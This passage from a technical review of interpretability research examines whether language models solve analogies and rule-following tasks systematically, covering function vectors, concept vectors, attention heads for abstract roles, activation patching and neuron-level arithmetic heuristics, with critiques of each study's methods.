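3. They ran the model on each shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from the first step, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They repeated this for every head and averaged the results over many tasks.
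4. They selected the heads with the largest effects and added up those heads' average outputs for the task.

In symbols, if āₕ(t) is the average output of head h on task t, and H is the set of selected heads, the function vector is

v(t) = Σ āₕ(t), summed over the heads h in H.

For GPT-J, H contained 10 of the model's 448 heads, and these were the same for every task. Todd and colleagues tested the vector by adding it to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the layers, both in prompts with shuffled examples and in prompts with no examples. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks.

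| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only the words each model got right when it had ten proper examples, though including the other words hardly changed the effects. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When the prompt was "The word 'x', means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the vector for opposites and 55.2% of the time with it.

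An offset between word vectors cannot represent opposites, so a function vector must work in some other way. Two further results support this. First, the vectors had almost no effect when Todd and colleagues added them in the last layers. An ordinary offset should work there too, so the vector seems to need later layers to carry out the task. Second, the vectors encode more than a list of likely answers. The vector for capitals favours words such as "Moscow" and "Paris" when converted directly into predictions. But when Todd and colleagues built new vectors that favoured every word to the same degree as the originals, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 29.0% for capitals, though only from 48.2% to 39.6% for opposites.

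Some function vectors can be combined. Todd and colleagues took the vector for giving the capital of the first country in a list, subtracted the vector for copying the first item, and added the vector for copying the last item. In GPT-J, the result produced the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the model was given ten examples of that task. The same method failed for translating the last word into French, with 6% accuracy compared with 45% from examples. These results suggest that choosing an item and transforming it are separate steps for some relations, as they would be in a systematic mechanism, but not for all.

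Function vectors are good evidence that a model can represent a relation separately from the words in the examples, and that this representation affects the answer. They do not show how the later layers produce the answer. A vector for opposites could start a general procedure, or it could make the model recall pairs memorized in training. Tasks such as naming capitals require some recall, since no rule derives "Warsaw" from "Poland".

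### Concept vectors

A systematic mechanism should use the same representation of "opposite" whether the words are English or French, and whether the question is open-ended or multiple-choice. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) tested this in two sizes of Llama 3.1. The function vectors for opposites were similar in English and French, but differed between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. In multiple-choice questions, the vectors for different relations were more similar to one another than to the vectors for the same relations in open-ended questions.

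They then used representational similarity analysis to search for attention heads that do represent a relation consistently. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and checked whether the outputs were more alike when the prompts shared a relation, whatever their language or format. A head's score is the rank correlation between these similarities and a table that contains 1 for every pair of prompts with the same relation and 0 for every other pair. Adding the outputs of the three highest-scoring heads gives a concept vector.

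For opposites, categories and translation, the best attention head scored 0.75. Concept vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of about 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The model often had a concept vector that matched the relation in the examples and still gave the wrong word.

For "previous" and "next", no head scored above 0.16. The prompts for "next" included familiar lists, as in Monday → Tuesday, and problems in which the model had to find the letter or word after an asterisk. The larger model got 98% of the list problems and 62% of the asterisk problems right, so it could do both kinds without a shared representation that this method could detect. But a solver could reasonably treat these as different relations, because the list problems depend on a memorized order and the asterisk problems depend on position in the prompt.

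Opiełka and colleagues also tried letter-string problems from Lewis and Mitchell, using only those with the relation "next". These did not share a representation with the other tasks either. The larger model solved 35% of them in the ordinary alphabet, 10% with two letters moved, and none with ten or twenty moved. They suggest that the missing representation explains why the model generalizes badly. But the model may not have worked out the relation in problems it nearly always failed, so there would have been no representation of "next" to find. They also acknowledge that their method detects only simple, linear representations, so "next" could be present in a more complicated form.

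To find out whether concept vectors affect answers, the researchers mixed examples of two tasks in one prompt, giving opposites for some words and French translations for others. Adding the concept vector for opposites made the model more likely to answer with an opposite. The function vector had a stronger effect than the concept vector when both came from English examples, but a weaker one when both came from French examples. With no examples in the prompt, the concept vector rarely produced the right answer (2% of the time in the larger model, compared with 58% for the function vector).

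*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extended the comparison to seven relations and four models. In one prompt, the examples mixed opposites with French translations, and the query was "salty". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added a vector for opposites to Llama 3.1 70B.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
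|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French, open-ended | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| English, multiple-choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector from French examples promoted the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the vector from multiple-choice questions promoted the bracket that starts an answer such as "(b)". These vectors therefore encoded both the format and the relation. The concept vectors promoted the same English word each time, but across all the prompts their effects were usually smaller than those of function vectors from English examples.

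The two kinds of vector also come from mostly different heads. In the four models, the 20 heads with the largest effect on answers and the 20 that represented relations most consistently had 1, 0, 4 and 1 heads in common. Concept vectors are consistent partly because the researchers chose the second group of heads for its consistency. The steering experiments are a more independent test because they used new prompts and measured the model's answers.

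This is the clearest evidence so far that a relation can be present in a model without being the main cause of its answers. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that models seem to solve these tasks in ways more tied to the format, even though they also form more abstract representations. They suggest that the concept heads may detect the relation and pass it to the function heads, or may be a backup that matters little in normal use. Replacing one head at a time could easily miss a backup, because other heads would already be doing the same work.

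A mechanism that uses one vector for opposites in open-ended questions and another in multiple-choice questions only partly fits each explanation of analogy. It is far more general than a rule about particular words, but it represents the same relation differently depending on the question format.

### Tracing the relation through an analogy

*The Curious Case of Analogies* followed relations through analogies with a single source pair, such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. The researchers built about 50,000 analogies from a database of facts and tested Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They left out relations with several possible answers or answers that change over time, and then applied two filters to each model:

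- To rule out missing knowledge, they kept an analogy only if the model could complete both "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is".
- To rule out shortcuts, they removed an analogy if the model could answer it without Jane Austen or without the whole first pair, for example from "1984 is to" alone.

From the remaining analogies, they sampled 500 that each model solved and 500 that it got wrong. The filters make the correct answers much better evidence that the model used the first pair. But because the filters removed the items that models could solve by this shortcut, the results cannot show how often models use it on ordinary analogies. In Johnson and colleagues' multiple-choice test, the best models could solve about 60% of the items from the third word alone.

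In the first experiment, the researchers blocked attention from the last token to one earlier part of the analogy at a time, across a fifth of the layers. Blocking the first term, Persuasion, made little difference. Blocking Jane Austen or 1984 in the middle and upper layers clearly lowered accuracy. These results make sense if the model combines the first two terms at the position of the second, which can attend to the first. On analogies the models got wrong, blocking the word "as" in the early and middle layers often changed the output, but the researchers counted any change, not only corrections.

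In the second experiment, the researchers tried to read the relation from the activations. They inserted the activation for Jane Austen in place of x in a new prompt, which begins "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and, after two more examples, ends "Persuasion is to x". If the model continued with "author of", they counted the relation as present. They used similar prompts for the third term and the last token. They also checked whether the activations contained facts about each item, for example by seeing whether the activation for Jane Austen led the model to mention things connected with her.

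Facts about the items appeared in the model's activations about equally often whether or not it solved the analogy, but the relation between the items appeared much more often when it did. This suggests that many failures occur because the model represents the facts about the items but not the relation.

However, the decoding method may overstate what the activations contain. The new prompt includes the word "Persuasion", so if the inserted activation carries only the identity of Jane Austen, the model could infer "author of" while processing the new prompt. For the third term, the prompt also includes the answer, George Orwell. These clues would not by themselves explain the difference between solved and failed analogies, but the failed ones may have involved relations that are harder to name.

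### Repairing wrong answers

The researchers next tried to correct the failures. For three relations ("author of", "composer of" and "official language of"), they replaced the first pair in each failed analogy with a pair from a solved analogy that had the same relation. If the model still failed, they copied the activation of the second term into the position of "as". They tried every combination of source and target layers and reported the one that worked best.

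| Model | Fixed by a new first pair | Remaining errors fixed by patching | Fixed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3% | 25.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6% | 30.5% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.4% | 38.1% | 61.9% |

The paper interprets the first column as errors in extracting the relation and the second as errors in applying it. In the second group, the needed information was apparently present at the second term but did not reach the later positions.

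The first column suggests that these models don't have a fully systematic mechanism. The new pair had the same relation as the old one, and the model knew the facts in both, so a systematic solver should have done equally well with either. However, such a solver might do worse with some pairs because they show their relation less clearly. One analogy in the study begins "True Romance is to Hans Zimmer", and someone who knows that Zimmer composed the film's music might still not see at once that the relation is "composer of". It might also be that any change to the prompt fixes some errors and causes others. Replacing the first pairs of solved analogies in the same way would test this by showing how many right answers become wrong.

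The success rates for patching are probably too high, because the researchers chose the best layers by looking at the results. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers, so there are 1,600 pairs of layers to copy from and into. Even if every pair had the same true success rate, the best of them would look better than average by chance. Choosing the layers on one set of analogies and testing them on another would remove this bias. The result is unlikely to be pure luck, though, because most successful patches copied from the early and middle layers of the second term into the early layers of "as". A control that copied an activation from an unrelated pair would show whether the patch must carry the right relation or only has to disturb the wrong answer.

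### A probe for story analogies

The paper also tested whether models distinguish analogous stories from stories that merely share words. It used 360 questions, each with a source story, an analogous story and a distractor that shared many nouns with the source. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the analogous story with the options in both orders. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did so on 197 questions, or 55%, compared with 25% expected from independent guesses.

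The researchers gave the model the source story and one of the other two, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. They then trained a linear probe on each head's output to predict whether the two stories were analogous, and tested it on held-out pairs. In layers 20 to 30, the probes averaged 82.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that these layers represent analogical structure.

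The distractors shared many nouns with the source stories, while the analogous stories shared few. A probe could do very well without any information about analogy by classifying stories with few shared nouns as analogous. The original questions also had two randomly chosen stories as wrong options, which the researchers left out. Those stories would presumably share few nouns with the source too, so a probe that still separated them from the analogous stories would be much better evidence that the activations contain information about analogy.

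Even a probe that passed this test would not show that the model uses the information. The model chose the wrong story or changed its choice when the order changed on 45% of the questions, so whatever the probes detected was often not enough to determine the answer.

### The Mutual Alignment Score

To look for the one-to-one matches of structure mapping in the activations, the paper uses a measure called the Mutual Alignment Score. It compares every token of the source story with every token of the other story, using the cosine similarity of their activations at one layer. Two tokens are a mutual match if each is the other's most similar token. With m tokens in one story and n in the other, the score is

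M = number of mutual matches / min(m, n)

Suppose one story is about water reaching a house through a pipe, and the other is about air reaching the lungs through the windpipe. The table gives invented similarities for three tokens from each story.

| | air | windpipe | lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| pipe | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| house | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

"Water" and "air" are each other's most similar tokens, so they are a mutual match. So are "pipe" and "windpipe". The token most similar to "lungs" is "house", but "house" is more similar to "air", so they do not match. The score is 2/3, or about 0.67. If the similarity of "house" and "lungs" rose from 0.45 to 0.60, all three pairs would match and the score would be 1.

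When a model chose the right story, the source had a higher score with the analogous story than with the distractor, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. When the model chose wrongly, the distractor had the higher score in most layers. Shared nouns explain this pattern less easily than they explain the probe result, because identical nouns should tend to match each other and raise the distractor's score. The pattern is only a correlation, however. Stronger alignment might lead the model to the right story, or stronger alignment and correct answers might both occur on easier questions.

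The score also captures only part of what structure mapping requires, because it counts mutual matches without checking whether they are correct or whether the relations between the matched items correspond. If the labels "air" and "lungs" at the top of the table were swapped and the numbers stayed the same, water would match lungs, but the score would still be 0.67. The wrong Zerdia story, which differs from the hawk story only in its causes and effects, could therefore get a high score.

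## Attention heads that appear to handle abstract roles

A systematic mechanism has to assign items to roles and then find the item that fills the required role. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* that language models do this in three stages, each performed by a different set of attention heads. Their co-author Taylor Webb also led the GPT-3 study that began the dispute.

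### A rule for random tokens

In the main task, the third item in each sequence repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (the ABB rule). The prompt gives two complete examples on separate lines, such as iac ^ ilege ^ iac and ptest ^ yi ^ ptest, and the model has to finish a third, ks ^ ixe ^, with ks.

Because the tokens are random, the model cannot rely on associations between them learned in training. Psychologists used patterns of this kind in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants can learn abstract rules. Llama-3.1 70B, the model that Yang and colleagues studied most closely, solved 95% of the problems.

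Induction heads, a type of attention head found earlier, can continue a simpler kind of pattern. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them by what they copy: if B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head promotes B as the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the mechanism in a small model with the sequence A B C A B. A head in an earlier layer adds information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C also holds information about the B before it. At the second B, the induction head uses this information to attend to the position of C, and then promotes C.

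Copying of this kind cannot complete `ks ^ ixe ^` with `ks`, because `ks` has never followed a caret. Neither `ks` nor `ixe` appears in the earlier examples, and the tokens that have followed a caret so far are `ilege`, `iac`, `yi`, `ptest` and `ixe`.

### The three stages

Yang and colleagues propose that the model finds ks as follows:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, turn tokens into roles. At the second iac, such a head compares the token with the earlier ones and finds that it matches the first item in its example. The head then passes on the position of the match instead of the token. Its output is therefore the same at the second ptest, which also matches the first item in its example. This shared output stands for the role A. In an ABB example, the match would be with the second item and the output would stand for B.
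2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict the next role. At the last caret, they attend to the third item of each complete example. Both carry the role A, so the prediction is A.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, use the predicted role to find the item that fills it in the unfinished example, and promote ks.

The last stage works only if the model has already linked A to ks, a step called binding. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposes that models bind items by adding the same abstract label to each. If a text says Ann lives in Rome and Ben lives in Oslo, "Ann" and "Rome" would share one label and "Ben" and "Oslo" another. To answer a question about Ben, the model would retrieve the city with Ben's label. When the researchers swapped the activations of two such attributes, the model still paired each with the right entity, so it was not relying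 on their order.

Yang and colleagues assume that a similar process binds roles to tokens, but binding may be less uniform. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes that models also retrieve items in two other ways, one of which uses the particular word in the question. A model that relied on that one would not be using roles alone.

### Separating roles from tokens

Changing the rule from ABA to ABB normally changes the answer too, from ks to ixe, so a patch that produced ixe could be carrying either the new role or the new token. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using pairs of prompts in which either the rule or the answer changes, but not both.

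| Prompt | Complete examples | Unfinished example | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe ? | ABA | ks |
| Different rule, same answer | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks ? | ABB | ks |
| Same rule, different answer | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ixe ks ? | ABA | ixe |

To test whether an attention head's output carries a role or a specific token, the researchers ran the prompt in the middle row, saved the head's output, and inserted it into the base run. If the output carries the token ks, the answer should stay the same, because ks is correct in both prompts. If it carries the role B, the model should switch to ixe, the second item of the base prompt's unfinished example.

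To test whether a head's output carries the token itself, they patched from the bottom row instead. Both prompts in this test follow the ABA pattern, so an output that carries only the role should leave the answer unchanged, while one that carries the token ixe should change the answer to ixe.

The researchers used the role test at the third item of each complete example to find symbol abstraction heads, and at the last position to find symbolic induction heads. They used the token test at the last position to find retrieval heads. They measured the effect of each patch with a causal mediation score:

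s = [L*(ixe) − L*(ks)] − [L(ixe) − L(ks)]

L is a token's logit in the base run, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. L* is its logit after the patch. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a score of 0.5 means that the patch multiplied the odds of ixe against ks by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

A score can be positive even if the answer stays the same. If ks starts out 20 times as likely as ixe, a score of 0.5 still leaves it about 12 times as likely. In Llama-3.1 70B, the highest scores for single heads were about 0.5 for symbol abstraction, 1 for symbolic induction and 1.2 for retrieval, and a score of 1.2 multiplies the odds by only about 3.

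The model has 5,120 attention heads, so about 256 would pass an ordinary 5% significance test by chance. Yang and colleagues set a stricter threshold, which kept the probability of even one head passing by chance below 5%. Relatively few heads passed, and they were in the early, middle and late layers, as predicted.

### What the heads represent

The heads also attended to the predicted positions. For instance, the symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first under ABA, and from the third to the second under ABB.

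The researchers then used representational similarity analysis, which Opiełka and colleagues had used to find their concept vectors. They made four prompts from each of 40 sets of tokens, so that the same token was sometimes A and sometimes B. A head's activations should be most alike when the role is the same if the head represents roles, or when the token is the same if it represents tokens. The table gives the correlation with each predicted pattern, roles first and tokens second.

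| Heads | Queries | Keys | Values | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.30, 0.41 | 0.62, 0.22 | 0.67, 0.17 | 0.56, 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | see below | see below | 0.69, 0.19 | 0.69, 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.50, 0.23 | 0.07, 0.55 | 0.11, 0.35 |

The retrieval heads fit the account well, since their queries resemble roles and their outputs resemble tokens. The symbol abstraction heads fit less well, because they are supposed to compare tokens but their keys resemble roles more than tokens.

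The researchers used longer patterns, such as AABA and ABCB, to test what the queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads represent. Both mainly represented an item's position within its example, with correlations of 0.63 for queries and 0.73 for keys. Correlations with the preceding role were lower, at 0.33 and 0.29, even though ordinary induction heads match on the preceding token and a symbolic version might do the same with roles. The second stage therefore seems closer to checking what filled the same position in earlier examples than to continuing a sequence of roles. This works when every example has the same layout, as in this task, but it might fail if the layout varied.

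The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads also keep some information about the tokens, so they are not purely abstract. Yang and colleagues argue that these outputs still contain an abstract subspace, meaning that some directions in the vector represent the role in the same way whatever the token is. To test this, they trained a linear probe to tell ABA from ABB and then ran it on prompts with entirely different tokens. The probe was 98.63% accurate on the outputs of the symbol abstraction heads and 98.10% accurate on those of the symbolic induction heads.

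The probe's accuracy is strong evidence that the heads represent something that doesn't depend on the tokens, though later heads may also use the rest of the output. But it is unclear what the probe detects, because with only two rules, "the third item has role A", "the rule is ABA" and "repeat the first item" always occur together. A model with two narrow instructions, one to repeat the first item and one to repeat the second, could produce the same results. These instructions would work for any tokens, so they are much more general than a rule about particular words. However, a model with a true role A should be able to use it in many patterns, including ones in which A fills other positions.

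Yang and colleagues leave open whether models carry out symbolic processes exactly or only approximate them. They add that a problem's content affects people's reasoning too, so perfect abstraction may be too high a standard for a humanlike mechanism.

### Whether the heads are necessary and sufficient

To test whether the model needs these heads, the researchers disabled them one after another, starting with the highest-scoring. For each of the three types, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, had the same effect only when they disabled almost all the heads in the model. They conclude that all three types are necessary and sufficient for the task.

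They call the heads "sufficient" because changing the heads' outputs changes the answer in a predictable way. This doesn't show that the heads can do the task by themselves, because the rest of the model runs normally during a patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difference with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and makes "Prize" more likely. If the prompt is two random words, patching in the neuron's activation from a "Nobel Peace" run is enough to produce "Prize". But the neuron had that activation only because the attention head had copied "Nobel" in the original run.

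Similarly, the saved output of a symbolic induction head includes the results of everything the model did in earlier layers. To show that the three types of head are sufficient together, researchers would have to disable the other parts of the model and check whether it can still do the task.

Patching also finds only the parts that respond to the difference between two prompts. The ABA and ABB prompts have the same length, separators and number of examples, so a head that marks where each example ends would score near zero, even if the model could not do the task without it.

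The ablations are better evidence that the heads are necessary, though they may disrupt more than the processing of roles. The random controls show that removing the same number of heads is not harmful in itself, but not which function of the removed heads matters. It would help to test whether the same ablations also impair simple copying, but the researchers measured only the ABA and ABB task.

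Even if this model needs these heads, another model might solve the task differently. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on nearly the same task. These models developed symbol abstraction heads but applied the rule without symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads.

### Induction heads and function vectors

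Yang and colleagues tested whether the symbolic induction heads were just ordinary induction heads. They gave the model a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much each head attended from a token to the one that had followed it the first time. This measure had a correlation of only 0.11 with the symbolic induction scores, so the two functions mostly belong to different heads.

The symbolic induction scores correlated much more strongly, at 0.86, with the measure Todd and colleagues used to find the heads behind function vectors. The researchers conclude that the two measures identify essentially the same heads. When they calculated the function-vector measure at the third item of each example, it correlated with the symbol abstraction scores instead, at 0.47. They suggest that symbol abstraction heads work out the rule in each example separately, and symbolic induction heads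 combine the results.

This overlap may explain how function vectors arise, but it also casts doubt on how abstract the roles are. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for opposites differed between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. If the same heads produce both the function vectors and the roles, the roles may also depend on the question format. The probe test could not detect such a dependence because it varied the tokens but not the format.

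### Other models and different numbers of examples

Yang and colleagues repeated the causal test on 12 other models, using ten examples per prompt. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were nearly perfect at the task and had significant heads of all three types. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads, which fits the claim that the task depends on these heads.

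However, the GPT-2 models did have significant symbolic induction and retrieval heads. The test for symbolic induction shows that a head at the last position carries information about the rule, but not where that information came from. A positive result for this second stage therefore does not establish the first.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studies how these heads behave as the number of examples grows. Gemma 2-2B follows the ABA rule 17% of the time after one example, 93% after four, and 99% after ten. This improvement could come from additional heads contributing or from the same heads having a stronger effect.

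In Gemma, three or four of the five highest-scoring heads for each stage stayed in the top five whether the prompt had one, two, four or ten examples. By chance, two such lists would share about 0.12 heads. The leading symbolic induction head's score rose from 1.4 to 9.0 with more examples. Llama 3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, but it was less clear in Qwen 3-4B, where the leading symbolic induction head scored 2.2 with one example, 3.5 with two and 1.7 with ten.

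Wessel then took the heads' outputs from a prompt with ten examples and inserted them into prompts with one example or none. A prompt with no examples, such as ks ^ ixe ^, contains no hint of the rule, so an ABA answer has to come from the inserted outputs. The table shows how often the models gave the ABA answer.

| Model and number of examples | No patch | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Symbolic induction, different tokens | Retrieval | All three |
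|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 1% | n/a | 31% | 23% | 17.5% | 56% |
| Gemma, one | 16.5% | 19.5% | 70.5% | 54% | 67% | 87.5% |
| Llama, none | 2.5% | n/a | 35.5% | 38.5% | 48% | 72% |
| Llama, one | 59.5% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 84.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen, none | 0% | n/a | 6.5% | 1% | 15.5% | 44% |
| Qwen, one | 27% | 57% | 82.5% | 56% | 86% | 95.5% |

Symbol abstraction heads act on the third item of a complete example, so Wessel could not patch them when there were no examples. Patching the same number of other heads, chosen at random, never raised the ABA rate by more than seven points.

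The last column is the most striking, but it is not the best evidence for abstract roles. The prompt that supplied the patch ended with the same unfinished example, so its retrieval heads already carried the answer. Wessel argues that inserting the answer alone would have raised accuracy to the usual 99%, but inserting it through only a few heads might not have.

Patches from prompts with different tokens are a better test because they cannot contain the answer. In Llama, symbolic induction patches worked about as well with different tokens as with the same ones, which supports the reply that the model uses an abstract subspace. With one example, different-token patches had only 69% of the effect of same-token patches in Gemma and 52% in Qwen, so token information in the heads' outputs apparently affects the answer in those two models.

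The table also shows that patching the symbol abstraction heads helped Llama and Qwen considerably but hardly helped Gemma. In Gemma, the causal evidence is therefore weaker for the first stage than for the other two stages.

### Supplying the rule as a vector

Wessel also built a function vector for each rule by averaging the outputs of 29 of Gemma's heads over many prompts with ten examples each. Because the prompts used different tokens, the average could not contain the answer to any particular problem. Wessel then added the vector to prompts with no examples, sometimes while disabling one type of head.

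| Condition | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| Vector added | 86% | 88.5% |
| Vector added, symbolic induction heads disabled | 65% | 89% |
| Vector added, retrieval heads disabled | 13% | 28.5% |
| Random vector of the same size | 0% | 0.5% |

A vector carrying the rule could largely replace the symbolic induction heads, as expected if those heads output the rule. The model needed its retrieval heads to combine this rule with the tokens in the prompt. This is some of the clearest evidence that the model separates the rule from the tokens.

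However, Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25, because at its original strength it raised the ABA rate to only 2%. A model might respond differently to such a strong signal than to its own activations.

Disabling the symbolic induction heads lowered accuracy on ABA but not on ABB, possibly because ABB is easier to solve by ordinary copying. In ks ^ ixe ^, the ABB answer is ixe, the token that followed the previous caret, so an ordinary induction head could promote it.

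Wessel concludes that examples strengthen the signal in a circuit the model already has. *Latent Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports something similar for a task with factual relations, such as linking a product to the city where its maker is headquartered. More examples gave the relevant circuit a stronger causal effect, and the circuit was weaker and noisier in a 2-billion-parameter model than in a 27-billion-parameter one.

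### Letter strings and verbal analogies

Because repeating a random token is a very simple relation, Yang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1 70B on letter strings and verbal analogies. They again used pairs of problems with the same answer but different relations.

In the letter strings, a successor problem might change i j k to i j l, while a predecessor problem might change j k l to i k l. Both results begin with i and end with l, but the first problem changes the last letter and the second changes the first letter. The model solved 99.2% of the successor problems and 82.0% of the predecessor problems.

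One verbal problem gave the synonym pairs impoverished : poor and courageous : brave, and the model had to complete the pair starting with "lazy". Its partner gave the opposites rich : poor and fearful : brave, and the pair to complete started with "energetic". The answer to both is "idle". The model preferred the correct word to the word that fits the other relation in 77.0% of the synonym problems and 88.4% of the opposite problems, compared with 50% for guessing.

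In both tasks, the three types of head again appeared in early, middle and late layers. This order is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because almost any solver would have to infer the relation from the examples before using it to choose an answer. Evidence that the model used the same heads each time would be stronger, so the researchers compared the heads' scores across relations and tasks.

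| Scores compared | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Successor and predecessor | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Synonyms and opposites | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |
| Random tokens and letter strings | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Random tokens and verbal analogies | 0.08 | 0.36 | −0.10 |
| Letter strings and verbal analogies | 0.08 | 0.34 | −0.05 |

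The correlations are moderate to high within the random-token and letter-string tasks, except for symbol abstraction in letter strings. They are much lower for most comparisons involving verbal analogies. Yang and colleagues conclude that the same general strategy solves all three tasks, and that some heads are specialized for particular tasks and relations. But a model with a separate routine for each relation could produce the same results if each routine went through similar stages. The results therefore do not show that one computation is reused across contents, which is one requirement for a systematic mechanism.

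Specialization alone does not easily explain the correlation of −0.63. If some heads handled synonyms and others handled opposites, most heads would handle neither, and the correlation should be close to zero. A strongly negative value suggests many heads pushed the answer in the expected direction in one test and the wrong direction in the other.

The design of the verbal problems may be responsible. A head that carries only the meaning of the last word ("lazy" or "energetic"), and no information about the relation, would get a positive score on the test for opposites and a negative score on the test for synonyms. The test for opposites patches the head's output from the "energetic" problem into the "lazy" problem, where the expected new answer is a word like "active", which the meaning of "energetic" would favour. The test for synonyms patches in the other direction, and the expected new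 answer is again "active", but the meaning of "lazy" would favour "idle". In the random-token task, the researchers averaged the two directions, which would cancel much of a bias like this, but they reported the directions separately for verbal analogies.

The evidence for symbol abstraction heads is also weak in the verbal task. The highest scores were about 0.06 for opposites and 0.14 for synonyms, so the strongest head changed the odds by about 15%.

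Letter strings seem to require another step after retrieval. In the random-token task, the answer is already in the prompt, but to change w x y to w x z, the model has to get from y to z. Yang and colleagues found that the MLP layers with the largest effects mostly came after the retrieval heads. They suggest that the model retrieves y and then uses the MLP layers to turn it into z, which resembles the process that Merullo and colleagues found for capital cities. This result doesn't establish whether those layers apply a general successor operation or recall 25 memorized pairs of letters.

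Wessel found more overlap between tasks in Gemma. The same symbolic induction head and the same retrieval head had the highest scores for both random tokens and letter strings, but the top symbol abstraction heads differed. A systematic model could show this pattern, because recognizing identical tokens requires a different comparison from recognizing that one letter follows another, while the later stages could be the same. Both studies used the ordinary alphabet, so neither tested these heads on the shuffled alphabets on which GPT-3 and GPT-4 performed poorly.

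## What a collection of heuristics looks like inside a model

Yang and colleagues predicted which attention heads a systematic model should have and what those heads should do. We need an equally specific description of a collection of heuristics to compare the two explanations. The most detailed one comes from arithmetic, where researchers know the correct procedure and can test a model on every pair of numbers in a range.

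### The parts that do arithmetic

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* studied four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300. Each number is one token, so the model has to produce the whole answer at once rather than digit by digit.

The researchers first looked for the model's arithmetic circuit, the smallest set of parts that can do the task. They replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its output on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17 =, and measured how far the prediction moved from the original answer towards the unrelated problem's answer. Only a few attention heads had much effect. Three of these were used for all four operations, and each copied the first number, the operator or the second number to the last position. MLP layers in the second half of the model then produced the answer, which a probe could read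 reliably only from about layer 16 of 32 onwards.

When the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the logit of the right answer. In the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each operation.

### Rules for ranges and remainders

The researchers next plotted how active each of these neurons was for every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron was active for additions with sums between roughly 240 and 300, and its output most strongly favoured the answers 250 to 259. Another responded to sums with a 6 in the tens place. In subtraction, one neuron was active when the two numbers were equal, and it favoured 0. Other neurons responded to only one of the numbers, for example when that number left a remainder of 2 after division by 5. These often favoured no particular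 answer and seemed to supply information to later layers.

To classify the neurons, Nikankin and colleagues listed possible rules based on ranges, remainders, digit patterns, equal numbers and, for division, small sets of results. For each neuron and rule, they compared the problems that fit the rule with an equal number of problems on which the neuron had the strongest effect. If at least 60% of the problems in the two sets matched, they counted the neuron as implementing the rule. By this test, 91% of the neurons implemented at least one rule. This is weak evidence by itself, because a long list of rules gives each neuron many chances to match one, and the researchers chose the threshold by judgment.

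The sum 36 + 59 shows how such rules could combine. In this invented example, three groups of neurons respond to the sum, and each group adds 2 to the logit of every answer that fits its rule. The table shows four possible answers.

| Rule | 94 | 95 | 105 | 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum is between 90 and 120 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The sum has a 9 in the tens place | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The sum ends in 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
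| Total | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

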